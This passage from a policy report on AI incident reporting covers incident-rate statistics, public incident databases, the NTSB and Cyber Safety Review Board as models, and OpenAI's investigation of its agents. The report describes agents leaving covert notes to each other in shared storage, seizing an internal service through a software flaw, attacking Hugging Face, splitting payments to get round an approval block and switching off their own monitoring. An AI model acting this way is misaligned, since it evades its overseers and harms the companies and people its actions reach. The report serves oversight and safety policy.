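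In an April letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for standardised monthly mileage by location and a single up-to-date record for each crash. It also wanted companies to code the type of damage, because "minor damage" seemed to mean a scratched bumper in some reports and a broken rear windscreen in others. Teoh and colleagues had sorted the crashes by reading the written accounts, a method they call unsustainable as incidents increase. An AI office could avoid much of this work by asking for the right fields from the start.

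### Measuring how much agents are used

The incident rate for agents could be measured per hour of operation, per completed task or per tool call. Suppose one supplier reports 12 unauthorised purchases in 3 million tasks and another reports 3 in 200,000. The first has four times as many events but a lower rate, 4 per million tasks against 15.

Failures per hour is a poor measure because agents keep getting faster. If an update halved the time an agent took over each task but did not change how often it failed per task, its failures per hour would double. Failures per task is a better measure, though tasks can range from booking a dental appointment to a week of programming. The best denominator is usually the number of opportunities for a particular failure. For unauthorised purchases, that is the number of purchases the agent made, and for break-ins it might be the number of tasks with internet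 access. Software can count all of these automatically, so suppliers could report them by model version at little cost.

Without such figures, the office could mistake growth in the use of agents for an increase in risk. Matias and Zhang note that Meta's Muse agent system, released in September 2026, quickly reached more than four million users. If the forty businesses in the earlier example tripled their use of agents, their expected count would rise from 2 to 6 even if the update had no fault.

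The use of downloadable models is harder to measure. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that services that distribute or run these models could publish counts of downloads, queries or users. Query counts would help a good deal, but download counts would help less because a business might run a model once or a million times after downloading it.

### What public databases can and cannot show

Until a federal office exists, most of the pooled evidence comes from public collections. The AI Incident Database depends on press stories, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses a machine learning model to search the news. Both are good at showing that a type of failure exists, and sometimes that it has happened in several countries or industries. A company about to deploy a purchasing agent can look up what has gone wrong with others.

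The AI Incident Database cannot show how often agents fail. According to Dixon and Frase, it held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents in September 2023, or about five reports per incident. The number of reports mainly measures publicity, because a story that many newspapers covered might have dozens, while an incident that no journalist heard about would have none.

Even the number of incidents depends on the editors' rules. Another collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository, had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023, about twice as many as the AI Incident Database, partly because it also includes controversies. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, though more than 700 crashes had been reported by then. A single entry is reasonable in a catalogue, but counting it as one incident would invalidate a Poisson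 calculation.

In an abstract for NIST's May workshop, Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database wrote that isolated incidents offer little insight into how likely they are to recur. Another speaker, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University, said that current incident records rely on second-hand accounts and lack information about the systems involved, and recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure and confidential submissions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* adds that most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society, so the companies with the best evidence contribute little.

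A collection of incidents drawn from press reports would also have given no early warning of the 2026 break-ins, because none of those described earlier became public before July. Public collections will still be useful once a federal office exists, because they may include incidents that companies should have reported but did not.

### Which risks would give a warning

Bommasani and colleagues argue that a reporting system can reveal harms nobody thought to look for, and that early repairs can prevent costly accidents. This is convincing for hazards that cause many small failures before a large one, but much less so for hazards whose first visible event is a disaster.

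| Hazard | How it would first appear | What pooled reports could do |
|---|---|---|
| A model update triples unauthorised purchases | A few extra events a month across many businesses | Give a warning within a few months |
| Several suppliers' agents guess default passwords | Scattered break-ins that use the same method | Give a warning, if reports describe the method |
| A model update makes agents slightly worse at dates | More of an already common mistake | Very little |
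| A shared payment tool fails overnight | Hundreds of failures on one day | Help to find the cause sooner |
| An agent copies itself from one computer to the next | One event, then thousands within hours | Almost nothing before it spreads |
| An agent gives someone decisive help with a biological weapon | One event | Nothing, unless companies had reported near misses |

The quarterly summaries proposed earlier may arrive too late even for the slow hazards. A company would have until the end of April to report a lesser event from January. By then the office would very probably notice the forty businesses' problem, because the expected count for the quarter would have risen from 6 to 18. But the faulty update would have been in use for almost four months. Large suppliers should therefore send monthly totals for a short list of events, while small deployers could still report quarterly.

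A self-spreading agent would move too fast for pooled reports to help contain it. If the number of infected computers doubled every hour, one would become more than a million in 20 hours, before the first phone call to the office was due. Companies and infrastructure operators would need automatic defences that did not depend on anyone reading a report.

A long period without disasters would also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If agents complete 10 million tasks without a particular kind of disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10 million, at the usual 95% confidence level. If agents then began completing 100 million tasks a month, the expected number of such disasters could be anywhere from zero to about 30 a month.

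Near misses offer the best chance of a warning about the most severe hazards, but the warning may come from a single company. Investigating the messages that OpenAI's agents left each other before the attack on Hugging Face did not require a national total, and the messages would not have triggered a statistical alarm set at 6 or even 3 reports. The office should set the alarm at one report for events on the short list of especially dangerous behaviour, such as an agent switching off its own monitoring.

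## Investigating incidents and spreading the lessons

An alarm at the central office only identifies a report, or a group of reports, that needs examining. The office still has to warn people who may be at risk, decide whether to investigate the case fully, publish the findings and check that companies make the repairs.

### Sorting and warning

An analyst who opens a new report first needs to know whether the agent is still running, and then whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends that UK officials follow a similar order, coordinating the response to a major incident before investigating its root causes.

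In the wholesaler's case, the software company had already suspended the agent when it sent its report, but other suppliers' agents might also split payments. A useful two-sentence warning could state that an agent may break up a large payment if it cannot get approval, and that suppliers should make their agents stop whenever the approval tool fails. It wouldn't need to name the wholesaler, and suppliers could act on it before anyone had confirmed the cause.

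Some warnings could help attackers. OpenAI's agents took over an internal service through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that many companies use to store software packages. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker. If a government office had published the details before JFrog had a fix, criminals could have used them against JFrog's other customers. The office should normally tell the maker first and everyone else once a fix exists, unless attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

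Transport investigators issue warnings before they finish their final report. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Six weeks later, investigators urged the FAA to close a helicopter route whenever planes were using certain runways. They had found 85 very close encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport in FAA data going back to 2021. The FAA had been collecting data on near misses for years but had not acted on these encounters.

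### What victims need to know

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the October federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. That is a little harsh, because the guidance covers coordination with affected parties. But it is voluntary and addresses the organisations that run agents, so victims cannot demand anything under it.

The 24-hour warning proposed earlier would give victims only the basic facts. Within a few days the company should also tell each victim:

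- when the agent was in its systems, and from which addresses
- which accounts, passwords and keys the agent used or saw
- what it copied, changed or deleted
- who now holds the copies, and when they will destroy them.

Companies can easily leave deletions out of their reports, as Anthropic did in its public account in July. A victim that knew only about stolen data might change its passwords but not think to restore a backup.

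Victims may also ignore the warning. An unexpected email saying that an AI model has broken into the recipient's database looks like a scam, and Anthropic reached only two of its three victims in July. The central office or CISA could confirm that a notice was genuine and call any company that did not reply.

State breach laws generally require the company that held personal data to notify the people affected, even if an outsider's agent took the data. The dental insurer would have to write to 4,000 patients, although the software company had the best record of whose files its agent had downloaded. A federal law should require the software company to give the insurer that record promptly.

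Victims should also see an investigation's findings before the public does, as families do after a plane crash. Victims may be able to correct mistakes in the findings about their own systems.

### Choosing cases

If a full investigation takes six specialists nine months, it uses four and a half years of working time, so a staff of 30 could finish six or seven a year. The office would have to settle most reports with a phone call or a request for logs.

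It should choose the cases that could teach other companies the most, which won't always be the ones that did the most damage. A large loss from a mistyped spending limit needs little explanation. The messages that OpenAI's agents left each other in May had done no visible harm, but nobody understood them, so they would have been an excellent case to investigate.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

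The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 because investigators inside the department would sometimes have had to criticise their superiors. The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board cannot write rules or fine anyone, so it has no regulatory record to defend.

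Its independence has limits. Members serve five-year terms, but the law lets the president remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before Brown's term ended.

NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, test wreckage, copy records and question witnesses. If a company refuses to cooperate, the board can issue a subpoena (a legal order to testify or hand over evidence) and ask a federal court to enforce it.

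The board has only about 400 staff and relies heavily on outside engineers. Under its party system, it invites the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and others to contribute technical experts, but not lawyers or insurers. The parties help to establish the facts and may propose findings. The board's staff write the analysis, and its members vote on the probable cause. In a 1999 study commissioned by the board, RAND warned that the party system creates conflicts of interest, because the same companies often face lawsuits over the crash. AI investigators would have to accept that risk too, since a developer's engineers will usually know its systems better than anyone else.

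The board separates facts from blame by issuing two kinds of report. Investigators' factual reports describe what happened, and people suing over the accident can use them in court. The board's own report contains its analysis and the probable cause, and federal law keeps it out of those lawsuits. The two-part company report proposed earlier follows the same principle. The separation is incomplete, because a probable cause often includes somebody's mistake, but the board does not decide who is legally liable. If the attorney general concludes that a crash may have been a deliberate crime, the FBI takes the lead. An AI investigator would need a similar rule for incidents in which criminals directed the agent.

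The NTSB has made more than 15,000 safety recommendations since 1967. Recipients don't have to adopt them, but they have adopted roughly four in five. The Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to the department and give reasons for any refusal. The board then tracks the recommendation publicly and decides whether the response was acceptable.

An 80% adoption rate can hide long delays. In 1970, after a collision in Connecticut, the board recommended automatic controls to prevent train collisions. Congress did not require them until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways did not finish installing them until 2020. An AI office should therefore publish how long each repair took as well as how many companies agreed to make one.

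### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in May 2021. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the board, the committee's chair compared its role in cyber intrusions to the NTSB's in plane, car and rail accidents. The two boards had little else in common. The CSRB was part of the Department of Homeland Security, and its members served while holding other jobs. The first 15 included officials from the NSA, the FBI and the Department of Defense, and employees of Google, Microsoft and Verizon.

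The board could not compel anyone to give it evidence. It also never produced a report on the SolarWinds attack, which Biden's order had told it to review first. Instead, it reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software.

Its third review, published in April 2024, was by far the most important. It examined a hack in May and June 2023, when hackers linked to China read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital credentials that give access to customers' mailboxes. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul. It made 25 recommendations to Microsoft, other cloud companies and the government.

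Microsoft announced in September 2023 that the hackers had probably found the key in data saved after a software crash. After the board repeatedly asked for the evidence, Microsoft corrected its announcement in March 2024 to say it had found no crash file containing the key. How the hackers got the key remains unknown. Without the board, the first explanation would probably have gone uncorrected, and other cloud companies might have prepared for the wrong problem.

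A board without subpoena power can still do valuable work when the company cooperates. Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate, because the US government was both a victim and a major customer. A start-up whose agent had broken into a dental insurer would have less to lose by refusing.

Conflicts of interest were another difficulty. Heather Adkins of Google, the deputy chair, recused herself from the Microsoft review because the two companies compete. A board for AI would face such conflicts constantly, because only a few companies train the most advanced models and many experts have worked for at least one of them.

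The CSRB ended in January 2025, when the new administration dismissed the members of all advisory committees at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The board was then investigating how hackers linked to China had broken into American phone companies, and it never finished. DHS (2023) had drafted a bill to establish the board in law and require it to conduct "independent and impartial reviews", though the board would have stayed inside the department. Congress did not pass the bill.

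### The November bill

After a series of technology outages, members of both parties proposed a board in November 2026 to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for federal AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. Like other pending bills, the board bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

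Whether such a board works will depend mostly on who sits on it, what it can demand and what makes it act. The last column of the table gives terms that would suit AI agents.

| | NTSB | CSRB | Suggested terms for an AI board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Presidential order | Act of Congress |
| Members | Five, full-time, confirmed by the Senate | Up to 20 officials and company employees, part-time | A few full-time members with no financial ties to AI companies |
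| Power to compel evidence | Yes | No | Yes, including logs and supervised access to models |
| What starts an investigation | Law requires one for most aircraft accidents; the board has more choice over other cases | A major cyber incident, or an order from the president or secretary | The board's own decision, plus automatic review of the gravest cases |
| Response to recommendations | Transportation secretary must answer within 90 days | None required | Companies and agencies answer within 90 days |

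The board should be separate from both the companies and the central office. If the office overlooked a warning, as the FAA did near Reagan National, someone else would have to investigate the office.

In July, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) published a Senate bill with a similar-sounding board, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, but that board would deal with testing advanced models before their public release. It might never have seen the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not intend to release that model.

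Congress can also investigate incidents itself. Johnson reports that House Democrats plan to do so. Committees can issue subpoenas, but they have few engineers, and a televised hearing is a poor place to ask the staff involved for a frank account of their mistakes.

### GovAI's proposal and the objections to it

GovAI recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Because it includes near misses, the rule could have covered the takeover of OpenAI's internal service, which happened days before the attack on Hugging Face. GovAI also recommends that developers be required to write repair plans and that the repairs be checked.

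Developers have a fair objection that investigations could expose trade secrets. To find out why an agent misbehaved, investigators may need to see how the company trained it, which a rival would pay a great deal to know. Investigators could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises and take away only their notes. The NTSB has handled manufacturers' confidential designs for decades. Leaks are still possible, particularly if an investigator later joins a competitor, so the law should restrict such moves for a year or two.

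The shortage of experts is harder to solve. People who can investigate advanced models can earn far more at the companies that build them than in government. The government could borrow specialists from universities and testing firms for individual cases if they disclosed their clients. But a firm such as Irregular could hardly be impartial in investigating its own test environment, and evaluators who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to offend it.

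Investigators would also depend on the developer's search tools, because nobody can read hundreds of millions of records by hand. Anthropic's automated search in July missed a break-in. If a developer's tool fails to detect some kinds of incidents, an investigator who uses it will miss them too.

Investigators can estimate how many violations the tool misses by planting known violations in the records and counting how many it finds. Suppose it finds 45 of 50, or 90%. If it also finds nine real violations, the best estimate of the true number is ten (9 ÷ 0.9), so it has probably missed one. With only 50 planted cases, the tool's true success rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. Even that range is too high if planted violations are easier to spot than real ones, which they may be.

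Investigations can also be too slow. The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a major one, and the CSRB took nearly eight months to finish its Microsoft review. By then, a developer may have replaced the model involved. Investigators could publish the basic facts within 30 days, as the NTSB usually does, and aim for a full report in six months. Much of what they learnt about monitoring and test environments would still apply to the next model.

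### What OpenAI's investigation answered

The attack on Hugging Face is the best test of whether voluntary investigations are good enough. OpenAI's August report was detailed and often unflattering. It traced the agents' behaviour to 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, which it could not reach. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent looked for the files through Artifactory and left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload a database file it needed. The next day, more agents found these notes and added their own, which created the message board.

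This finding is valuable to other developers, who can look for impossible tasks in their training data and for shared storage where agents could leave notes. OpenAI also explained that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, so the attack resulted partly from qualities OpenAI had wanted.

The investigation faced some outside pressure. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details in early August, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the report appeared. METR examined the case from outside the company, but it could do so only because OpenAI cooperated.

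GovAI says the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. The table shows where an investigator with legal powers could have inquired further.

| Question | OpenAI's answer | What an independent investigator could add |
|---|---|---|
| How did the behaviour start? | An impossible task, then notes in shared storage | A check for the same pattern at other developers |
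| Why did the warnings not stop it? | Staff let a flagged run continue in June | Interviews with those staff, without their employer present |
| Could customers' agents do the same? | The tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and software | Repeat tests, including on products other than ChatGPT |
| Will the repairs work? | Alerts will reach staff within 30 minutes, and unresolved problems will pause the work automatically | Unannounced tests of the alerts |

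The hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but its value depends on the starting rate. If agents attacked infrastructure in one task in 1,000 under test conditions, the rate for customers would be one in 100,000. Ten million tasks a month would still produce about 100 attempts each month.

The promised repairs would be easy to check. An inspector could stage a harmless violation at two in the morning and see whether anyone received an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI may well run such tests itself, but other companies and the public have to take its word for the results.

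### Passing lessons to other companies

Most companies won't read a long investigation report, so the office should turn each lesson into something they can use, and a test is often best. In the wholesaler's case, the test would be the rerun with the approval tool switched off. If the office published a version without the customer's data, every supplier could try it on its own agents in an afternoon. Developers might train their models to pass the published version without fixing the underlying fault, so the office should keep a few variants private.

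Developers already have a private channel for sharing warnings. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how much they use this channel. The agreement covers only national security and public safety risks, and companies that only deploy agents would not receive the warnings.

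OpenAI has also begun to publish more voluntarily. In September it introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, and released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Such reports are useful to other developers, but OpenAI decides what goes into them.

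### Across borders

Agents can act across national borders as easily as across company networks. OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board and breached an Australian government portal. An American office could investigate the developer but would need help from the victims' governments to get much of the other evidence.

An international treaty sets rules for investigating plane crashes. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed, built, registered and operated may each send a representative. If the same rules applied to AI, Australia would have led the Medicare investigation and the United States would have taken part. Under the treaty, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

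AI is not close to having anything so formal, but Singapore has proposed a first step. On 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for an international incident-reporting pilot at a virtual meeting that Norway and Finland hosted for 22 countries and the European Commission. Wong drew on aviation's practice of studying incidents and near misses. AsiaOne reports that interested countries would agree on common incident categories and on what information to share, then test ways to exchange it securely before considering anything larger.

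Wong also argued that most knowledge about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see failures. Many of those failures do not meet existing reporting thresholds. The pilot could therefore collect evidence that no developer has, if participating countries first set up ways to gather it from these users.

Starting with a few willing countries is sensible, because they can check whether their definitions match before anyone depends on the totals. The American and OECD definitions, for example, differ on break-ins that do no damage. Legal protection is a bigger obstacle, because an act of Congress that stops American courts from using a company's explanation would not bind courts in Singapore or Germany. The central office should therefore tell other countries the type of event, the cause and the remedy, but leave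 out the company's name unless the company agrees or people in those countries are in danger.

Canada wants to move faster, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 3 December that countries needed to set up a global AI safety board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). A permanent board could eventually run the exchange that Singapore wants to test. But it would depend on national offices to collect the reports, and the United States, where most leading developers are based, has not yet chosen an office to do this.
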